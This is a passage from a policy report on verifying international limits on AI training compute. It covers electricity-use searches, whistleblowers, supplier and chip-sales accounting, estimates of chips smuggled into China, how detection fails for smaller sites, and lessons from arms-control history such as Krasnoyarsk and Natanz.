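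A false alarm can bring police to an innocent person's home. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the people who sued, told EFF that sheriff's deputies came to the house twice, and on the second visit said SMUD had reported high electricity use and accused Nguyen of growing marijuana. Nguyen had never grown any. EFF also says that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of the lists before passing it on, so who handles the flagged addresses matters as much as how accurate the test is.

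A search for AI clusters would be less intrusive, because it could leave out homes, which have stronger legal protection than businesses. But it would still examine every remaining customer to find a few suspects, which is what the Sacramento court objected to. British Columbia had a similar dispute. Carney reports that BC Hydro gave police the bills of thousands of customers a year in response to specific requests, but successfully fought the city of North Vancouver's attempt to get a list of everyone who used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day.

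Legislators could probably remove the obstacle in California. The court ruled under a state statute and dismissed the claim that the program violated the state constitution, so a new law could create an exception for enforcing an AI agreement. Other states have their own rules, and a national search would probably need a federal law.

### Why the method doesn't transfer to a rival's grid

Parshall limits the conclusion to a government searching its own grid with meters it trusts. If the United States and China checked each other this way, each would depend on data from the country being checked. Energy balancing is convincing because a thief can tamper with one meter but not with the utility's meter upstream. But a government that controls the utility can make the two readings agree.

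A foreign verifier could ask to install its own meters, but it would need them on very many lines and would still depend on the host country for customer records. The inspections would be harder to accept, because even in the favorable 131-cluster case, Chinese inspectors would enter about 2,650 American businesses a year, and American inspectors would enter Chinese ones. The businesses that use enough power to mask the largest clusters include refineries, chemical plants and semiconductor factories, which have valuable secrets.

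The calculation also depends on a complete list of possible hosts. Parshall built the American figure of 235,000 from government surveys of buildings and factories, and a rival would have to trust those surveys. If a government put its clusters on military bases missing from the list, inspectors would never find them by randomly visiting the listed businesses.

The method could still help one country judge how well another polices its private companies. Foreign observers could pick sites at random from the host government's list and join the visits, which would show whether the inspections were real.

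## Learning from contractors, suppliers and staff

Random inspections take thousands of visits because inspectors don't know where to look. An electrician who had wired a hidden cluster could tell them. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and staff interviews, neither of which needs new technology, among the methods that could reveal any kind of violation, from a secret building to a falsely declared training run.

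### The people who know

The workforce at the Stargate site in Abilene is unusually well documented. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By November, Crusoe was thanking 7,000 tradespeople who came every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) gives Oracle's figures of up to 9,000 workers and nearly 20 million hours. Spread across 9,000 people, that would be about 2,200 hours each, or 44 weeks of 50 hours. Building crews usually turn over faster than that, so more than 9,000 people have probably worked there.

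Far fewer people run a data center than build one. Gizmodo reported that the Abilene site was set to employ only 57. Oracle advertised some of those jobs publicly. Data Center Dynamics found openings for at least 35 technicians, along with three site leads and a security manager.

This table adapts Baker and colleagues' list of the people who would know about undeclared computing.

| People | What they could tell a verifier | When they learn it |
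|---|---|---|
| Utility staff | Power requested and start date | Usually before construction |
| Equipment makers | What they shipped, and where | From the order onward |
| Builders and delivery drivers | Location, layout and the names of contractors | During construction |
| Electricians and cooling engineers | Power and cooling for each hall | In the months before opening |
| Server technicians | Type and number of chips | From installation onward |
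| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Who is paying, and who owns the chips | Throughout |
| AI researchers and engineers | What the chips are doing | Once the work begins |

Builders are the largest group, and they know enough to expose an undeclared site. Only people in the last few rows of the table know enough to expose a forbidden run at a declared site, but there can still be many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the research, though a data center would still need people to build and maintain it.

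### Can thousands of people keep a secret?

Epoch AI argues that a site built by thousands of people from many organizations is hard to keep secret, because vetting them all is difficult and the cooling equipment is visible anyway. It calls the common comparison with the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt".

But the Manhattan Project was much larger than Abilene. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked all of their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had known about it for years through sources such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A verifier's position is closer to the Soviet Union's than to the public's, so the example partly supports Epoch AI.

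The Soviet Union's record is less encouraging. Its biological weapons organization, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments didn't get a detailed inside account until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected.

Both projects told most workers only what their own task required. It is harder to hide an AI data center's purpose this way, because its server racks need much more power than ordinary ones. An electrician would probably realize what the building was for, but might not know whether it was on a treaty register.

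The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if each of n people has the same independent chance p of telling a verifier:

chance that at least one person tells = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are only illustrative. The middle row is for a 32 MW site, which is big enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 740 days. It would need about 200 builders if the workforce is proportional to power, based on roughly 8,000 builders at Abilene, which is planned for 1.2 GW.

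| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 57 | 0.6% | 6% | 44% |

Epoch AI's argument is therefore strong for a gigawatt campus but much weaker for the smaller site that a government willing to cheat slowly would need. Secrecy measures also lower the chance of a leak from every worker at once. A government could use only vetted workers, although AI Frontiers notes that a standard American background check can take months or years, which would slow construction.

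Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But splitting a run among small clusters doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of people who know about them. If two people knew about each of the 131 clusters in Parshall's 10²⁶ FLOP case, 262 people could reveal what they know.

### What contractors' NDAs can and cannot forbid

Contractors' NDAs are rarely public. In construction, such agreements typically cover drawings, equipment lists, prices and schedules, and many forbid taking photographs or naming the client. Suppliers accept similar terms. For *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, Chow (2026) interviewed two electricians from Abilene who would speak only anonymously because they had signed NDAs. Managers say the agreements are needed to protect trade secrets.

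The electricians talked about summer heat, drinking water and 60-hour weeks. Their NDAs didn't stop them from complaining about these conditions, but that is weak evidence that they would reveal what the client most wanted to hide.

Chow also used records that no NDA covers, including workplace-safety files, lawsuits and a log of 14 emergency calls. These named several contractors, among them a glass company and a firm whose worker fell while insulating pipes. A truck driver who had delivered a box of electrical components filed one of the lawsuits. A verifier could use such records to learn which companies had worked at a site and then look for people to interview.

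American law limits what an NDA can forbid. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids someone to report a crime to the police. Workers can report hazards to OSHA even if they have signed an NDA. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

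A breach of an AI agreement could fall outside all of these exceptions. A treaty binds governments, so unless Congress also made it illegal for companies to keep undeclared chips, a worker who reported them might not be reporting a violation of law. The 2016 act covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to international inspectors.

If a private company is cheating, a worker can tell the US government, which can tell its treaty partners. But if the government runs the site, the project is probably classified, and describing it to a foreign inspector could be a serious crime. The law implementing an agreement could address this by making it an offense to hide chips and by allowing workers to report to the inspectors.

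### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Congress has written whistleblower protections into more than fifty statutes besides the main one for government employees, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These laws cover particular subjects, and no federal law limits AI compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI workers. It applies to companies that develop models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could break the limit without being subject to SB 53. Companies subject to the act may not retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, or use a contract to silence them. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would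 not protect an electrician on a subcontractor's payroll or a technician who only replaces servers. It is also unlikely to help someone working abroad.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of any federal violation connected with developing or using AI, which could include an undeclared data center if federal law required companies to declare them. The European Union's whistleblower directive already covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, though that act doesn't cap compute.

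### Rewards and protection abroad

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Scher and colleagues would protect people who report concealed chips, and they mention air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors as possible sources. Wasil and colleagues extend the idea to local residents and recommend anonymous channels, legal support, payment for verified information and protection across borders.

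The usual model for paying whistleblowers is the SEC's program, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). In an example from Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement. A government caught hiding a data center is unlikely to pay a fine, so an AI program would need its own fund.

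Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation may matter more than paying them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Moral motives appeared to play a part in at least 87% of cases and money in 27%, though rewards were seldom available.

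All 30 whistleblowers got their information out, so we can't tell from this sample how many others kept quiet. Most were mid-level employees or executives, so they may be a poor guide to what construction workers at data centers would do. In the 19 cases where ongoing wrongdoing had a known end date, it had typically lasted about three years, longer than the 740 days in which a cheat could finish a training run.

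Someone who exposes a government's secret project may have to leave the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It estimates that whistleblower programs could be ready in under a year. Scher would extend asylum to the whistleblower's family, since a government could punish relatives who stayed behind.

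### Who sits in on the interview

In an interview program, verifiers choose people to question instead of waiting for someone to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that the person's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, whereas Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral places. Oversight by the home country protects it from spying but could stop a frightened employee from saying anything useful.

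Baker and colleagues try to solve this by making every interview look the same. The host country would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier had secured. Each person would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not identify a whistleblower. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance. If the verifier asked about trade secrets, the host could learn of it from its employees.

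Talking to employees could help even if they didn't know about any violation. A verifier could ask a technician how many racks a hall contains and compare the answer with the declaration. This seems the most useful way to question builders and maintenance staff, who know the equipment well but may never have seen the register.

Sending everyone in the industry on such visits would be impractical. Baker and colleagues note that TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, so verifiers would have to focus on the most relevant. They would also need to check that the host was sending the right people, for instance by looking for published researchers who were missing from the list.

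### Suppliers' order books

Suppliers' records can reveal a site even if no one agrees to an interview. Epoch AI notes that plans for one data center Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators. At 2–3 MW each, they could supply 476–714 MW. A supplier selling that many generators knows where the site is and roughly how large it is.

An agreement could require manufacturers to report large deliveries, which verifiers would compare with the register:

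unexplained equipment = deliveries − equipment at declared sites − equipment with another known use

Hospitals and factories also buy generators and chillers, so the last term would be large and uncertain. Liquid-cooling parts that fit onto the chips are more specific to AI. Nvidia's standard liquid-cooled rack holds 72 chips, so one Abilene building with 49,000 chips needs about 680 racks. An order for the cooling parts would therefore also give a good estimate of the number of chips, which could be compared with chip sales records.

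Air-cooled servers don't need these parts, and a buyer could order through several distributors or stockpile equipment before an agreement began. Baker and colleagues consider supplier information a supplement to stronger methods because a determined cheat can get around it, though doing so may involve more people. To hide a data center underwater, for instance, a government might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in building there.

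As with gas turbines, a foreign verifier would learn most about imported equipment, since a government could tell its own manufacturers what to report.

### False reports and accusations of spying

A rival company or a dismissed worker could invent a violation, and an intelligence service could do so to get inspectors into a factory it wanted to see. Rewards would make false reports more tempting. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after a report has been independently confirmed.

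Reports about activity inside a site can be hard to confirm or refute. Souders wrote that Oracle's review did not substantiate the central claims about Abilene, while Chow reported that Oracle declined to provide the data behind its own safety figures. A report that a large building exists is much easier to check, because satellite images can usually confirm it once a tip has narrowed the search. Checking a tip about 16 chips in a basement would still require a visit.

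The host government may treat any contact with foreign inspectors as espionage. China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could easily include the layout of a state data center. An agreement could define a narrow set of facts that staff may report, such as a site's location and number of chips, and require each party to exempt those reports from its secrecy laws. The exemption would protect staff only if their government honored it.

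### Authoritarian states

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. The supporting evidence on whistleblowers comes mostly from open societies. Nearly three-quarters of Beri and Baker's cases were American, partly because of how they chose the sample. Most of the whistleblowers eventually took their information outside their organizations, but a worker in a country without independent courts or a free press may have nowhere safe to take it.

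Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could physically or digitally block its employees from contacting verifiers. Regular interviews are meant to prevent this, but a government wouldn't send staff to them from a site it denied having. It could also restrict the project to a small group of loyal, closely watched people. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards and asylum could overcome such precautions. The most likely source may be someone who, like Pasechnik, has already left the country. Verifiers would then learn about the site only when that person chose to defect.

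## Estimating how much compute has not been found

Searches and informants can lead a verifier to hidden sites, but they don't show how much is left to find. Chip production gives a way to estimate that, because every AI data center needs chips and only a few companies make them. The check is a subtraction:

compute to explain = compute of all chips produced − compute at known sites

The result includes any hidden chips, but also chips in warehouses, on their way to customers and at ordinary sites that nobody has listed, so it is not an estimate of hidden compute.

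Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates production from chip companies' revenue, typical prices and media reports. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of its 90% intervals for particular chips and periods span a factor of about two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because the company has disclosed some of its shipments, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium. The total leaves out smaller chipmakers and does not subtract chips that have worn out.

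Even a 1% error in a figure of 20 million H100-equivalents amounts to 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 73 days on the assumptions used earlier.

An agreement could replace most of this estimation with records. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would collect several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The government would compare these with the clusters that owners had declared. Foreign inspectors might see only samples, which would protect commercial secrets but leave the inspectors relying on the host government for the rest. This method works better for chips that cross a border, because the seller's country has its own records, whereas the records of Huawei's domestic sales would all come from China.

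### What the largest sites leave unexplained

Epoch AI's public database lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The unlisted compute follows from the coverage:

unlisted compute = listed compute × (1 ÷ coverage − 1)

The last column of the table assumes that unlisted sites get as much compute from each megawatt as listed ones.

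| Coverage | Unlisted compute, relative to listed | IT power of unlisted sites |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.27 times | 4 GW |
| 46% | 1.2 times | 18 GW |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 35 GW |

The unlisted amount is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly nine. A site that could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 740 days needs about 20 MW of IT power, which is half a percent of the smallest figure in the table. Such a site is too small to detect by subtracting these totals.

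Most of the unlisted compute is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out those that opened before 2024. A 40 MW data center in Frankfurt could be missing from the database even if its owner has made no effort to hide it. Coverage also depends on how long people have been looking. Koopmanschap and Barten's mid-2026 analysis put the database's share of the world's AI chips at only 15%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but much of the increase probably came from researchers adding sites that had never been secret.

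Delivery times can create a large gap too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025. The gap comes entirely from its assumption that chips take three months to go into service. A verifier who compared sales with operating sites on the same date would find a fifth of the world's AI compute missing, even if everyone was honest.

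No country has yet had to declare its chips, so no site counts as undeclared for the purposes of an agreement. A register would make the remainder much more informative, because owners would have to list the small, old and foreign sites that Epoch AI leaves out.

### Tracing chips to their owners

More compute has a known owner than a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, a unit of compute, and not physical chips, because the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

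Epoch AI traces Nvidia's chips mainly through the company's disclosures to investors. Nvidia has said that about half of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Analysts have estimated how much of that half comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, and Epoch AI checks some of those estimates against the companies' capital spending.

The method is much more precise for companies that disclose more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has published its chip count and power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips in service should have earned $4.93 billion in revenue in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

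About a quarter of Nvidia's compute has no listed owner. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold most of it, and some belongs to national AI projects or to companies such as Tesla.

The ownership figures are also getting old. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the total to almost exactly 15.7 million, so Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is also for the end of 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If sales kept growing, a table that stops at the end of 2025 now leaves out a large part of the world's AI compute.

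Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the other chips, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days, so a cluster of that size could still be used for any violation that the proposed agreements are meant to prevent.

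It also assumes that no chips with a known owner are in a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where chips are, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer using them. A government could ask a cooperative company to move 5% of its chips to a secret building, and they would still count as traced. Inspectors can still use ownership data to identify whom to question, since a company that bought 500,000 chips should be able to show them where each one is.

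### Estimating how many chips were smuggled into China

American export controls have already tested chip accounting against people trying to evade it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have shipped some there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

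Epoch AI reached this range by combining two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. These allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

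The last term, the detection rate, matters most, and no one has measured it. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% makes the estimate eight times as large. The median estimate from this method is about 530,000.

The other method starts from the Chinese market, where selling the chips is legal and reporters have talked to dealers. Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of the number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with an even wider interval.

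The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but some cases appear in both sets of evidence. Other estimates also share sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It takes its 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose model Epoch AI also adapted for the dealer method. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

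Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The claim is defensible when smuggling is compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but ChinaTalk's breakdown of the compute that Chinese companies can use shows that it is much harder to defend for China.

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
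|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 |

The ranges are narrow where companies publish sales, but companies sometimes have reasons not to, which makes the ranges wide. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say.

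Smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret data centers. If the Chinese government joined an agreement, it might declare them all, since importing them broke American law, not Chinese law. But if it left 660,000 H100-equivalents undeclared and gathered them in one place, it could use them to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about three weeks.

### Fifty thousand chips that Nvidia could not find

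The result of the accounting check at Megaspeed is still in dispute, even though the check involved one buyer, one main supplier and known imports. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

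Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, chips that looked smuggled were in storage, and Epoch AI's list of allegations should shrink by up to 39%. But Grunewald cites a newer report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list, although some chips may be counted in both.

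Comparing shipments with a buyer's electricity supply can expose an implausible order sooner, and without a site visit. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald estimates that the servers would have needed over 100 MW of data center capacity, in a country that had only a few hundred megawatts of it in total.

Customs records offer another check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through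 a third country, so the gap is grounds for investigation but not a count of smuggled chips. The gap also appeared only because Chinese customs recorded the servers, and a government hiding chips from a treaty partner could tell its customs officials not to record them.

### The size at which detection fails

Accounting can show that chips are missing, but verifiers then have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten rated how well several methods would find sites of different sizes, both when the owner actively hides the site and when the owner makes no effort to. The last row adds the largest training run each site could complete in 146 days, under the assumptions used earlier.

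| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
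| Power monitoring, active concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Largest run in 146 days | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, but detection gets sharply worse for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The three methods might therefore support a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but all of them fail at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even for undisguised sites.

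Information from people and documents loses less of its effectiveness as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten rate it as partly effective even for an unconcealed site with 100 H100-equivalents.

Smaller sites are also harder to tell apart because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

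The table is based on little evidence. The satellite threshold of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, Clymer's classifier. The ratings for aircraft follow largely from those for satellites, because both show only the outside of a building. The concealment ratings come from reasoning about what a cheater could do, and Koopmanschap and Barten call the subject under-investigated. So "fails" in the table is a judgment about published methods, not a measured detection rate.

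The threshold will also move as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that pace, a cluster that needs 10 MW today could be replaced in five years by one that needs about 1 MW, which is well within the range that satellites fail to detect. An agreement that stopped chip development would prevent most of this change.

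### Combining several weak methods

A site that escapes one method may not escape the next. If the methods fail independently, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether another will miss, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their miss rates:

chance that all miss = miss rate 1 × miss rate 2 × miss rate 3 × …

Suppose that news reports, permits and local officials would each miss half of all undeclared sites. If each source's chance of missing a site doesn't depend on whether the others miss it, all three would miss only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the sites, and together they would find the other 87.5%.

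Proposals for verification rely on this effect. Baker and colleagues divide their methods into six layers that they consider largely independent. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites and power monitoring are independent, because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. That is true of many sites, but a cheater could evade both methods by putting the chips inside a smelter or chemical plant that already runs day and night.

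The three sources in the example are much less independent. In Beaver Dam, a shell company signed an NDA that kept officials quiet about Meta's project, which left reporters little to go on. The shell company also kept Meta's name out of the paperwork. A searcher who checked all three sources in 2024 could have found nothing in any of them because the same secrecy arrangement affected them all.

The calculation changes a great deal if such arrangements are common. Suppose that 40% of undeclared sites have one that silences all three sources, and that at the other sites each source misses only one in six. Each source still misses half of the sites overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5), so its individual record looks exactly as before. But the chance that all three miss is now:

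0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ ≈ 40%

Satellites help less than one might expect, because searchers often need a tip to know where to look, as they did for Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Suppose a satellite search misses 20% of sites when another source has given a tip and 70% when none has. If there are tips for about 60% of sites, the search misses about 40% of sites overall.

| Sources and assumptions | Chance that all miss |
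|---|---|
| News, permits and officials, if independent | 12.5% |
| The same three, if one arrangement can silence them all | 40% |
| All three plus satellites, if all four are independent | 5% |
| All three plus satellites, with shared secrecy and tips | 28% |

All of these miss rates are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. But the sources in the last two rows have the same individual miss rates, and a verifier who wrongly assumed they were independent would expect to miss one site in 20 while actually missing more than one in four. Whether either figure is acceptable is a political question. War on the Rocks makes the same point about the nuclear test-ban talks, where each government had to decide how much remaining uncertainty to accept.

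Shared secrecy can also work in the verifier's favor, because exposing one shell company can make several sources useful at once.

A verifier can avoid counting the same evidence several times by asking whose silence would make each source fail. A developer's NDAs can silence a county and its contractors, but not the state grid operator or the company that sold the chips, and they can't block foreign satellite imagery. County-level secrecy also wouldn't much affect random inspections like those Parshall proposes, because they don't depend on tips.

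If the home government runs the site, it controls the domestic records, so together they count as little more than one source. The evidence it doesn't control comes mainly from other countries' satellites, foreign chipmakers' sales records and people who have left the country. If the country makes its own chips, the government controls many of the sales records too.

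## How arms control treaties have dealt with hidden sites and secrets

Arms control inspectors have dealt with hidden weapons sites for decades. Their experience gives some idea of how long a secret data center might go unnoticed and how inspectors could enter one without learning its owner's other secrets.

### How long hidden sites stayed hidden

The starting dates in this table are approximate, and some governments may have known about a site earlier than they have admitted.

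| Site or program | Work began | Others learned of it | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons program | About 1974 | 1989 | About 15 years | A defector |
| Iraq's secret nuclear program | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 10 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, Soviet Union | Early 1981 | July 1983 | 2 to 2.5 years | American satellites |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | Mid-2002 | 1 to 2 years | American intelligence and an exile group, then commercial images |
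| Three missile silo fields, China | Early 2020 to spring 2021 | Summer 2021 | About 4 to 16 months | Independent researchers with commercial images |
| Underground hall near Natanz | September 2020 | December 2020 | 3 months | Independent researchers with commercial images |

The Soviet biological program lasted so long partly because no inspector had the right to look for it. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and had 189 member states by May 2025, according to VERTIC (2025), but it has no inspection system. Western governments grew suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Pasechnik did not defect until ten years later.

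Mauricio Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq's secret nuclear program used buildings next to facilities the country had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors visited the declared facilities to account for nuclear material there, and they missed the secret program in the neighboring buildings. The negotiators of the inspection rules had partly assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant.

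The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 760 kilometers inside its nearest border. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, clouds and long winter nights delayed its discovery. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated the radar's age by comparing it with others of the same type. Its transmitter had reached a stage that one earlier radar reached after about two years and another after two and a half.

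The satellite images showed where the radar was but not what it was for. The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged from the 20-degree tilt of the antennas that the radar would warn of missile attacks. The Los Angeles Times described it as a possible "battle manager" for interceptor missiles. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, a use the treaty allowed at any location.

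The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University. A Swedish company's satellite photo of the site appeared in a defense magazine four months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). But Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze did not admit the violation until October 1989, more than six years after the radar's discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. A government accused of training a forbidden model could similarly claim for years that it was using the data center for something legal.

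### From Natanz to China's silos

Several sources contributed to the exposure of Natanz. On August 14, 2002, an Iranian exile group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was using front companies to build secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012). Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) disputes the credit the group often gets for the discovery, arguing that American intelligence had been watching the construction and that somebody leaked the information to the exiles. The strongest evidence is a trade journal's report that the IAEA had received the sites' exact coordinates about two months before the press conference.

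The exiles also misidentified Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) used their information to locate the site in commercial satellite images and judged that it was probably a uranium enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors didn't see the site until February 2003, about eight months after the agency received the coordinates.

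Iran could argue that its silence was legal because its agreement with the IAEA did not require it to admit inspectors to a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived. It could therefore build most of the plant before that duty began. Albright and Hinderstein note that many other governments had accepted a stricter rule that required them to report a facility before building it.

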